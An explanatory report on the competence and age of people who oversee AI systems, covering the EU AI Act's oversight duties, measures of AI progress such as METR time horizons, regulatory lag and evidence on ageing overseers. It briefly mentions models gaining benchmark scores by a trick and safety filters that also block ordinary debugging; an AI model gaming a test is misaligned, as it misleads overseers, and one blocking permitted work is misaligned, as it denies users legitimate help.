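# The age and skill gap between AI systems and the people who oversee them

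## What does it take to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system or its maker does, judge it, and have the power to correct or stop it. Doctors check the diagnoses that software suggests, courts rule on evidence that software helped to produce, and regulators inspect the companies that sell the software. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. All of this oversight depends on people who know enough to notice when something is wrong. Whether they do is an open question, partly because many of them finished their training before today's systems existed, and partly because the systems keep getting better at the work the overseers have to check.

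The definition includes the power to correct or stop the system because watching alone changes nothing. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines oversight as a human operator monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and a Council of Europe document repeats that definition. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) rule out observers who can only watch as a risk comes true. They also rule out people with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a way to raise objections that nobody acts on.

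### Checking a case and governing a system

Case-level and institutional oversight of AI systems call for quite different knowledge. In case-level oversight, a person checks individual outputs of a system. For example, a radiologist looks at a head scan on which an AI tool has marked a likely haemorrhage, then accepts or corrects the finding. In institutional oversight, a body such as a parliament, court or regulator sets rules for AI systems and their makers and enforces them. If several hospitals report that the same tool is missing bleeds, for instance, the national authority for product safety might order the maker to withdraw it. The authority may make that decision without ever looking at a patient's scan, and the radiologist has no say in it.

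The distinction between them is less clear inside a large organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides a hospital's own oversight into layers. A radiologist corrects individual patients' reports in real time. A system designer monitors the tool over many patients for drift (a loss of accuracy over time) and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer collects patient reports and can force a retraining. Some faults are visible only from the later layers. Even an excellent recruiter who reviews AI-scored applications one at a time could never find out that the system scores women lower on average, because that pattern appears only across many applications.

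Each level can also rely on the other without good reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warned that organisations that use automated systems and the people affected by them may both assume that human operators will catch every anomaly. It added that if lawmakers base rules on that assumption, the resulting duties may be too vague to protect anyone.

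### The parts of competence

An overseer's competence at catching mistakes has five parts: domain expertise, AI literacy, information about the system, time, and authority to overrule it. The overseer brings the first two, but the other three come from the employer and the system's maker, so even a very well-trained overseer can lack them.

Domain expertise is skill in the work itself, such as medicine or law, with or without any knowledge of AI. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a physician whose long experience of a disease makes it easier to tell when a system has diagnosed it wrongly. AI literacy means knowing what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to use them sensibly. It can come from training, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at spotting them on the job. AI fluency goes well beyond literacy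 and means having enough technical and practical command of AI to judge a system's behaviour without help. Complaints that an official "doesn't understand AI" often fail to distinguish literacy from fluency, and it is far from clear that every overseer needs fluency.

The information an overseer needs is harder to specify. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of detecting signals, and break it into stages at which it can fail. First, the relevant cue has to be available, such as a confidence estimate, a log, or a sign that today's cases differ from the data the developers trained the system on. The overseer then has to notice the cue, which a cluttered screen can prevent, and read it correctly. A confidence score of 70% is easy to notice, but it is of little use to someone who doesn't know how often the system is right when it reports 70%.

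Time pressure can prevent overseers from understanding a problem and, in extreme cases, from acting on it, if the option to override lasts only a moment. Authority to override also requires more than an override button. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the EDPS's conditions, includes the ability to act independently "without fear of repercussions". Sterz and colleagues describe a subtler problem, in which an employer requires a written justification for every override and overseers who doubt they could defend their reasons let outputs stand that they would otherwise have changed.

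Even all five parts together are not quite sufficient. The theory that Sterz and colleagues propose has four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if all of them hold to a degree that suits the context:

- causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, sufficient knowledge of the situation and of what would reduce the risk;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out;
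- fitting intentions, actually wanting to reduce the risk.

Authority supplies causal power, while expertise, literacy, information and time mostly supply epistemic access. The list of five leaves out attention and motive. A person who supervises a fleet of self-driving vehicles on an uneventful night may know everything necessary and still stop paying attention. A hiring manager whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates has a reason not to look too hard for unfairness in the ranking. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition. They think it makes the four conditions more likely to hold, though they doubt that a person without it could be effective at all.

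On their account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an employee who could not have known that an output was wrong is not responsible for letting it through, whatever their formal role. In practice, according to Gaube and colleagues, responsibility for a failure can shift from the designers or the organisation to the individual overseer, who becomes the scapegoat.

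An overseer can have several parts of competence and still be unable to do the job. In a small exercise reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that had graded students' exam answers in their own subjects. The experts had the domain knowledge and a printed sample solution, but only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or under 15 seconds an answer, including reading time. Many of them tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Afterwards they asked for, among other things, some insight into the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions, so that they could focus on where it was likely to be weak. Faas and colleagues had told participants to try out approaches to the task and were studying how the work felt, so the exercise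 does not measure how many errors experts miss. Still, with so little time per answer, the experts would have gained little from knowing more about programming or psychology, and much more from two extra hours or a list of the question types the grader tends to get wrong.

Using AI creates two further problems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that people no longer practice because a machine does the work.

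Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for overseers to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, the inattention can become a habit that psychologists call "learned carelessness". Deskilling more slowly erodes the domain expertise that overseers need to check the system, and Gaube and colleagues regard it as a central dilemma of the field. If both effects are real and large, an overseer who was competent when appointed may not remain so.

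### What EU law asks of overseers

The AI Act is the fullest legal statement of what an overseer should be able to do. It divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. For the head-scan tool, the provider is the software company and the deployer is the hospital. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the European Commission's draft guidelines human involvement is required for high-risk systems but doesn't affect whether a system is classed as high-risk.

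Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

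Point (a) is the ability to properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Point (b) is the ability to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Point (c) is the ability to interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available interpretation tools. Point (d) is the ability to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) is the ability to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

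Of the five parts of competence, this list covers information and AI literacy well, and it requires an override. It doesn't mention domain expertise, which anyone would need to interpret a marked-up brain scan correctly, or time. A grading system with a clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a working override button might satisfy every point in Article 14(4) and still give its overseer only 15 seconds per answer.

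Point (b) is the strangest of the five because it asks a manufacturer to address the psychology of its customers' employees. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that such a requirement is difficult to enforce, partly because responsibility is divided between provider and deployer. It is also unclear what an inspector would look for. A line of text on the login screen arguably enables awareness, but a person can be aware of the bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards, the technical documents that companies can follow to show compliance, should refer to the state of research on automation bias and on how people work with AI, which would at least tie the duty to evidence about what helps.

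Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces on camera footage. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception covers police forces and border agencies, which are probably among the main users.

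How much a second person adds depends on whether the two people check separately. Sterz and colleagues describe how a machine's answer anchors people, so that once they have seen it, they notice the evidence that fits it. Two officers who both start from the system's match may therefore make the same mistake. They might do better to form a view before seeing the match, although people tend to like a system less when it forces them to think first. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example with two designated overseers. When they wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk that each overseer would leave the checking to the other.

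Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns only the product, while Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as "the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system while it is in use. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

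Article 3, which sets out the Act's definitions, defines neither "competence" nor "human oversight". The natural reading is that an overseer needs whatever competence the tasks in Article 14(4) require for the system at hand. On that reading, the standard rises as systems become more capable and harder to follow. "Necessary support" could perhaps include enough time, but Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so staffing levels and caseloads remain largely its own decision. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 covers the case where no available person has the competence the system requires. Gaube and colleagues list what to do in that case among their field's open questions.

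EU data protection law already had a simpler version of the same test. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a company cannot avoid the restriction by having an employee approve the results without examining them. According to guidance on the Spanish data protection authority's (AEPD) page *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Regulators have since tried to make such phrases concrete. EDPS (2026), a checklist for human intervention, calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people is high. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the checklist includes scenario-based training, decision logs and a review after failures, all of which an auditor could ask to see.

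Article 4 of the AI Act applies much more widely than Articles 14 and 26, because it covers the staff of every provider and deployer, whether or not the system is high-risk. But lawmakers have weakened it. It originally told companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (quoted in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and added that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026).

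The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8 of the preamble. Stakeholders had reported that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and data indicated that it created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The legislators added that AI literacy ought to be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". In place of the stricter duty, the Commission and the member states must now help companies to comply, and the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

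The point about small firms is reasonable. A bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails is a deployer too, and a legal duty to bring its staff to a "sufficient" level would be a poor use of their time. But the recital cites no figures, and it does not discuss whether the old duty had made anyone better at using or checking AI. That duty was already fairly soft, since the European Commission had advised that it did not oblige employers to measure what their employees knew. An earlier proposal, from November 2025, would have gone further and replaced the mandatory duty, as Digital Watch reported in *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The remaining duty is binding, but it requires an effort rather than any level of knowledge. An inspector who could once have asked whether a company's staff knew enough would now probably ask whether the company did something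 to help them learn.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, so the standard for high-risk systems is still "necessary competence". But those articles will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the Act's main rule on what a company's staff must know about AI. The amendment also requires the Commission to identify cases in which existing product-safety law can replace parts of the Act, possibly including Article 14, provided that the level of protection does not fall.

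### Two gaps that are easy to confuse

When people say that overseers cannot keep up with AI, they may mean that older people in authority know less about the technology than younger people do, which is a gap between generations. They may also mean that the system is better, faster or more opaque than anyone who might check it, which is a gap between the machine and people of any age. If the trouble is that a senior official has never used a chatbot, a younger replacement might well do better, but so might the official after a few weeks of practice. In the grading exercise, replacing a lecturer of 60 with one of 30 would not help with the time limit, because both would have 15 seconds.

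Even where age matters, being older could help or hurt. Younger overseers may be more familiar with AI tools, while older ones have usually had more time to build domain expertise, and checking a diagnosis or a contract draws on both.

Developers build many AI systems to improve on the decisions of human experts, which creates a skill gap when those same experts become the overseers. Sterz and colleagues call this ironic. An overseer can still be useful without being better than the system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting its errors, and combining with it so that the pair outperforms either alone. A weaker overseer can often take over if the failure is obvious, and can catch errors that people find easy to see, but the third goal is much harder to achieve.

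An overseer who is less accurate than an AI system can add errors by overruling it. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 99% of the time. Its overseer is right 90% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the system, and overrules it whenever they disagree. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 10 errors and the overseer corrects 9 of them, but the overseer also wrongly overrules 99 of the system's 990 correct answers. This raises the number of errors from 10 to 100. To do any good, the overseer would have to tell the 9 justified disagreements from the 99 mistaken ones, and being younger does not in itself make the overseer better at this.

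## How fast does AI move compared with laws, careers and training?

An overseer who outperforms an AI system today may do worse than its replacement next year, because the leading companies release new models every few months. Doctors, judges and legislators train for years and stay in their posts for years, and a major law can also take years to make. Comparing these speeds takes care, because researchers measure AI's progress in specialized units, none of which measures how hard a system is to oversee.

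### Two measures of AI's pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single scale of general capability. This lets Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, compare models over periods long enough for the best ones to reach the top of any single benchmark. Scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 at 150, so a 20-point difference equals the progress between those two models.

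The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. That is a rise of about 12 points in five months, roughly twice the earlier pace.

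METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reached a similar figure in a study of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate relies partly on the same index, so it is only weak confirmation.

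METR's best-known measure of an AI model is its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured in hours of work for a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

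GPT-5 was estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Models usually finish several times faster than people do, so this does not mean that GPT-5 works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varied between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

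METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The trend since 2019 is slower, with a doubling time that METR (2026) put at 196 days in January 2026.

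Even METR has trouble keeping up with new models. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the newest models. Each evaluation takes at least a week or two, and in the summer METR's page still listed three recent models, including GPT-5.5, without a result.

### A term of office, measured in doublings

A measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. If d is 3.6, the measure grows by a factor of about 100 during a 24-month term in the US House of Representatives. At that rate, if a model could handle a one-week task when a member took office, its successor at the end of the term would be able to handle a task that takes about two years of full-time work.

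| Period | Length | Growth if d = 3.6 months | Growth if d = 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House term | 2 years | about 100 times | about 13 times |
| Residency in internal medicine (US) | 3 years | about 1,000 times | about 48 times |
| Postgraduate training in diagnostic radiology (US) | 5 years | about 100,000 times | about 640 times |

The last row shows how unreliable these extrapolations are. A hundred thousand weeks is about 2,000 years of work, and METR could never time a person on a task that long. Small errors in d also change the results a lot. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the uncertainty in the human times was treated. That is reassuring about the trend, but changing d by 10% either way would still put the growth over a House term anywhere from 67 to 170 times. The horizons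 of individual models are even less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Many overseers serve far longer than a House term. US senators serve six years and members of the European Parliament five. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single 12-year term. US federal judges may stay for life, and Stephen Breyer sat on the Supreme Court for nearly 28 years. An American doctor who started medical school in 2019 and did a three-year residency would typically have finished in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-2, the oldest model in METR's series, the year that doctor started, and Claude Fable 5 came out the month the residency ended.

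These comparisons make the human side look slower than it is, though. The length of a career limits how quickly people are replaced, not how quickly they learn. It takes a decade to replace a cohort of doctors, but a practising doctor can learn a new tool's strengths and weaknesses in much less time, and a legislator can hire someone who already knows them.

### Why a longer task may be no harder to check

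The time horizon measures how long a person needs to do a task, not how hard the result is to check, so a hundredfold rise in the horizon does not make oversight a hundred times harder. METR chose most of its original tasks so that a program could score them. If a model writes software that must pass a set of tests, an overseer can run the tests in minutes, whether the work would have taken a person an hour or a week. The tests can mislead, and METR has people review runs in which a model may have gained its score by a trick. Reading a head scan is a short task by comparison, but there may be no quick way to tell whether the reading was right.

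The horizon measures difficulty for AI unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

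Models also do worse on work that can't be scored automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The newest models had nonetheless risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

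*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of that gap must come from comparing tidy tasks with messy ones, so it is weak evidence that the benchmark trend is false, but it is a good reason not to apply the trend to a hospital or a court. Slower progress on work that needs judgment gives its overseers more time to adapt, but mistakes in such work are also the hardest for them to prove.

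### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Before the current wave of AI, lawyers already called the mismatch between technology and law the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant, an American law professor, described it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) and saw the gap widening from both sides. Technology is accelerating, but legislators tend to write rules as though it would stay the same. The institutions that could update those rules are slowing down: legislatures deadlock, agencies have to complete more procedural steps before they can issue a regulation, and courts have backlogs. The remedies Marchant considered include expiry dates and scheduled reviews, which force a legislature to look at a law again.

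The British scholar David Collingridge had identified another difficulty three decades earlier, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are plain, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of the book's examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car expected the worst problem to be dust from untarred roads.

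A faster legislature would help with Marchant's problem, that laws lag behind technology, but would do little about Collingridge's, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. In 1908, a parliament able to pass a law overnight would have passed one about the dust raised by cars. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this either, so he advised preferring choices that are easy to reverse and finding ways to detect mistakes early. A legislature can follow this advice without knowing how a technology will turn out, which is useful for AI because its course is hard to predict.

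### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act seems to be a clear example of the pacing problem. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems largely by the purpose their makers intended, such as screening job applicants, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single purpose to classify because it can draft a job advert, summarise a patient's notes or write a program.

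The member states had drafted provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release and included them in the negotiating position they adopted six days after it. The European Parliament added more in 2023, and the final law has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in technology and the enforcement of a rule that fits it, so it can continue after a law enters into force. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. The duties for high-risk systems will take longer. An amending law of July 2026 moved those for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products,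 such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. At 14 points a year, scores on Epoch's index would rise by nearly 19 points during the 16-month delay for hiring and credit, almost the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The speed of AI does not easily explain the delay in regulating hiring tools. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's applications. The European Commission knew about this risk when it proposed the AI Act, and its proposal listed hiring as high-risk. The Act's duties for such tools will nevertheless take effect nine years after the Reuters report. That lag is more than twice as long as the one for general-purpose models, which had no separate rules in the proposal.

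In recital 2 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council explained that delays to technical standards, national authorities and certification arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards, which show companies how to comply, by April 2025, but they missed the date. Without a standard, the maker of a hiring tool knows that a person must be able to oversee it effectively, but has no agreed way to show that someone can.

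In the recital, the legislators justify their own decision and mention neither new models nor the politics. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The pace of AI may also have contributed, since it is harder to write a standard for a product that keeps changing. But most of this delay looks administrative and political, and the EU could have shortened it by starting work on the standards and setting up the national authorities earlier.

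The amending law itself passed quickly. The legislators signed it less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. They also used it to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, citing developments since the original Act. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because their providers have not taken adequate precautions. Recital 12 ties "adequate" to state-of-the-art safeguards, so the requirement should become stricter as the safeguards improve, without another amendment. Marchant's complaint about rules that stand still applies less to a rule written this way.

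### Does law have to lag?

Laws that predate a new technology can still apply to it. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's 2016 general data protection law to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it about a month later with clearer privacy information and an age check. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and decided the case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation.

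Such laws go out of date slowly because they describe a harm or a kind of conduct without specifying the technology. But they mostly work after the event, and only for harms that earlier lawmakers or judges had recognised. When a new model becomes better at finding ways into hospital computers, nobody has a claim comparable to that of a passenger who paid too much for a ticket, at least until someone uses the model to break into one.

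There is also a reasonable case for deliberately letting the law lag behind AI. If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within a year, the new law would have had no separate rules for the general-purpose models that most people were about to use. Legislators who wait can write rules for harms that have occurred, and may find that some of the harms they feared never happen.

But waiting helps only if someone collects information in the meantime and the technology can still be changed afterward. Neither is guaranteed with AI. METR's difficulties suggest that useful measurements are getting harder to make, and hospitals and employers are already building their work around these tools. By Collingridge's reasoning, early measures should be easy to undo and should reveal mistakes, as incident reports and access for outside testers do, so that waiting produces the evidence needed to justify it.

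The US government showed in June 2026 how fast it can act without a new law. That month an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on sale for three days. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

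The government acted within three days, which is faster than any measure of AI progress, so law does not always lag behind AI. But it acted through export controls, which were a poor fit because they exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. Congress has never said what a company must show before it may release a powerful model at home. Fable 5 came back with stricter filters on coding and cybersecurity requests, which pass risky ones to an older model, according to AINauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*. The filters can also catch ordinary debugging. An official would need to understand the model to judge whether the filters stop enough dangerous requests to justify that drawback, and the power to withdraw a model within three days does not give officials that understanding.

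## Is age the problem?

Critics often blame officials' poor grasp of AI on their age, and many American officials are old. In the table below, the figures for Congress come from the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), the figure for judges from Maryland Today's *America's Graying Judiciary*, and the figure for doctors from the *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025). The other figures are rounded from official statistics.

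| Group | Average age | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges | 70 (median) | 2023 |
| US senators | 63.9 | January 2025 |
| US representatives | 57.9 | January 2025 |
| Licensed US doctors | 51.8 | 2024 |
| Members of the UK House of Commons | about 50 | 2024 |
| Members of the German Bundestag | about 47 | 2025 |
| US federal employees | about 47 | before the job cuts of 2025 |
| US accountants and auditors | low to mid 40s (median) | 2024 |

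The last two rows are only a rough guide, since most accountants never audit an AI system and most federal employees don't regulate anything. The median for judges probably includes those on "senior status", who have given up full-time work but still hear cases. The Federal Judicial Center's *Demography of Article III Judges, 1789-2020* counts them in its age charts. Including them seems right, because they presided over roughly 15 to 25% of completed federal district court trials between 1997 and 2015.

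Young legislators are rare in most of the world. *Youth participation in national parliaments* (Joshi, 2026) found that 19.0% of members of parliament were 40 or younger and 2.8% were 30 or younger.

### Ageing, generation and training

A 65-year-old judge might miss an invented quotation in an AI-written brief for at least three reasons. Ageing may have slowed the judge's reading or weakened their memory. The judge may belong to a generation that grew up with printed law reports and trusts anything that looks like one. Or the judge may have left law school 40 years ago and not taken a course on software since. A lighter caseload might help with the effects of ageing, and a course might help with the lack of training. A generation's habits fade as its members retire.

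A survey taken at one time cannot separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because everyone who was 60 in 2023 was born at about the same time. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives this warning about its Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. In the vast majority of them, people aged 55 to 65 had the lowest average scores in literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving (solving problems whose conditions may change along the way). But scores differed much more by education than by age. In literacy, people aged 25 to 34 outscored those aged 45 to 54 by 15 points, while graduates outscored people without an upper secondary education by 76, according to the OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*.

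To isolate the effect of ageing, researchers have to test the same people twice. In *Age and Cognitive Skills* (2024), Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues used a German sample of 3,263 adults who took the OECD's tests in 2011 or 2012 and again about three and a half years later. They calculated the average change in score at each age and joined the changes into a curve. They also corrected for luck, since someone who scores unusually badly on one test tends to do better on the next without having learned anything.

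Average skills rose into the forties, then literacy fell slightly and numeracy fell more steeply. But among people who used their skills more than average at work and at home, skills did not decline at any age studied. White-collar and university-educated workers in this group kept improving past their forties.

Most judges, doctors and legislators presumably belong to that group, so the result is encouraging. But the sample stopped at 65, which leaves out the typical federal judge and many senators. The result also doesn't prove that practice preserves skill, because people who stay sharp may be more likely to keep demanding jobs.

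The evidence on older judges is less reassuring. The political scientists Ryan Black, Ryan Owens and Patrick Wohlfarth analysed thousands of opinions from US federal appeals courts. Maryland Today reports that, in archives from one of these courts, judges aged about 50 took an average of 46 days to circulate an opinion, while those aged about 75 took 101. Older judges were also more likely to copy wording from the lawyers' briefs and to adopt their colleagues' views. A judge who copies a passage from a brief could also copy a citation that a chatbot invented. This link to AI is speculative, however, because the researchers were studying ageing.

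Averages are also a poor guide to any one judge. In *Aging Judges*, Shen stresses that brains age differently, even though processing speed generally falls with age. The ABA Journal's *Knowing when it's time to hang up the robe* describes early results from a study in which judges scored high on executive function, which includes planning and organising. The researchers were still aiming for 75 participants, and judges who worry about their memory may be less willing to volunteer.

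Studies of doctors provide some evidence on time since training. In 2005 Niteesh Choudhry and two colleagues reviewed 62 comparisons of doctors' experience with the quality of their care. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in just over half of the comparisons, and better on every measure in only one. Many of the comparisons tested knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which favours doctors who learned those guidelines recently.

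Patients' survival is a more direct measure. In 2017 Yusuke Tsugawa and colleagues studied more than 700,000 hospital admissions of older Americans. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that 10.8% of those treated by doctors under 40 died within 30 days, compared with 12.1% of those treated by doctors aged 60 or over. The difference did not appear among doctors who saw many patients. This fits the German finding about regular use, although the study could not separate a doctor's age from when they trained.

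### The "digital native"

The American writer Marc Prensky popularised the term "digital natives" in 2001 for young people who had grown up with computers and supposedly thought differently as a result. Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in 2008 and found little support for the existence of such a distinct generation, and as much variation within generations as between them. Later tests of teenagers also cast doubt on the idea. In the 2023 round of an international study of computer skills, 43% of eighth-grade students in the participating EU countries fell short of the basic level.

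Later generations don't necessarily have better general skills either. *Ageing and literacy skills*, which combined three international surveys, found that more recent birth cohorts had lower literacy in most of the participating countries. Hanushek and colleagues are wary of this method because scores from different surveys are hard to compare, so the finding is far from settled. Still, it suggests that people over 55 don't score low simply because their generation is less capable.

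Younger people use AI more. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 58% of American adults under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over. This experience probably gives younger overseers a head start in AI literacy, since it is hard to learn where a tool fails without trying it. But the survey measured only use, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has had little practice at catching its mistakes in a medical record.

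Hardly anyone in a position of authority grew up with AI chatbots. Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, was 25 when ChatGPT appeared. A 40-year-old regulator and a 65-year-old one both had to learn about chatbots as working adults. The younger one may have learned faster, but has at most a few more years of practice.

For legislators, age also seems to affect what they pay attention to. The political scientist James Curry told Roll Call (*Congress' wide age gap comes into focus*, 2026) that older members spend more time on low-profile issues that matter to older people, whatever their districts look like. That could leave less time for AI, though Curry was talking about subjects such as elder care, not technology. In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) found many members over 70 who don't use AI, but also some in their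 seventies who use it often.

### What experience is worth

Hanushek and colleagues note that attention, memory and processing speed tend to decline from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge peak later. An overseer with a few seconds to stop a vehicle depends on the abilities that decline early, but one with an afternoon to review a contract can make more use of vocabulary and general knowledge.

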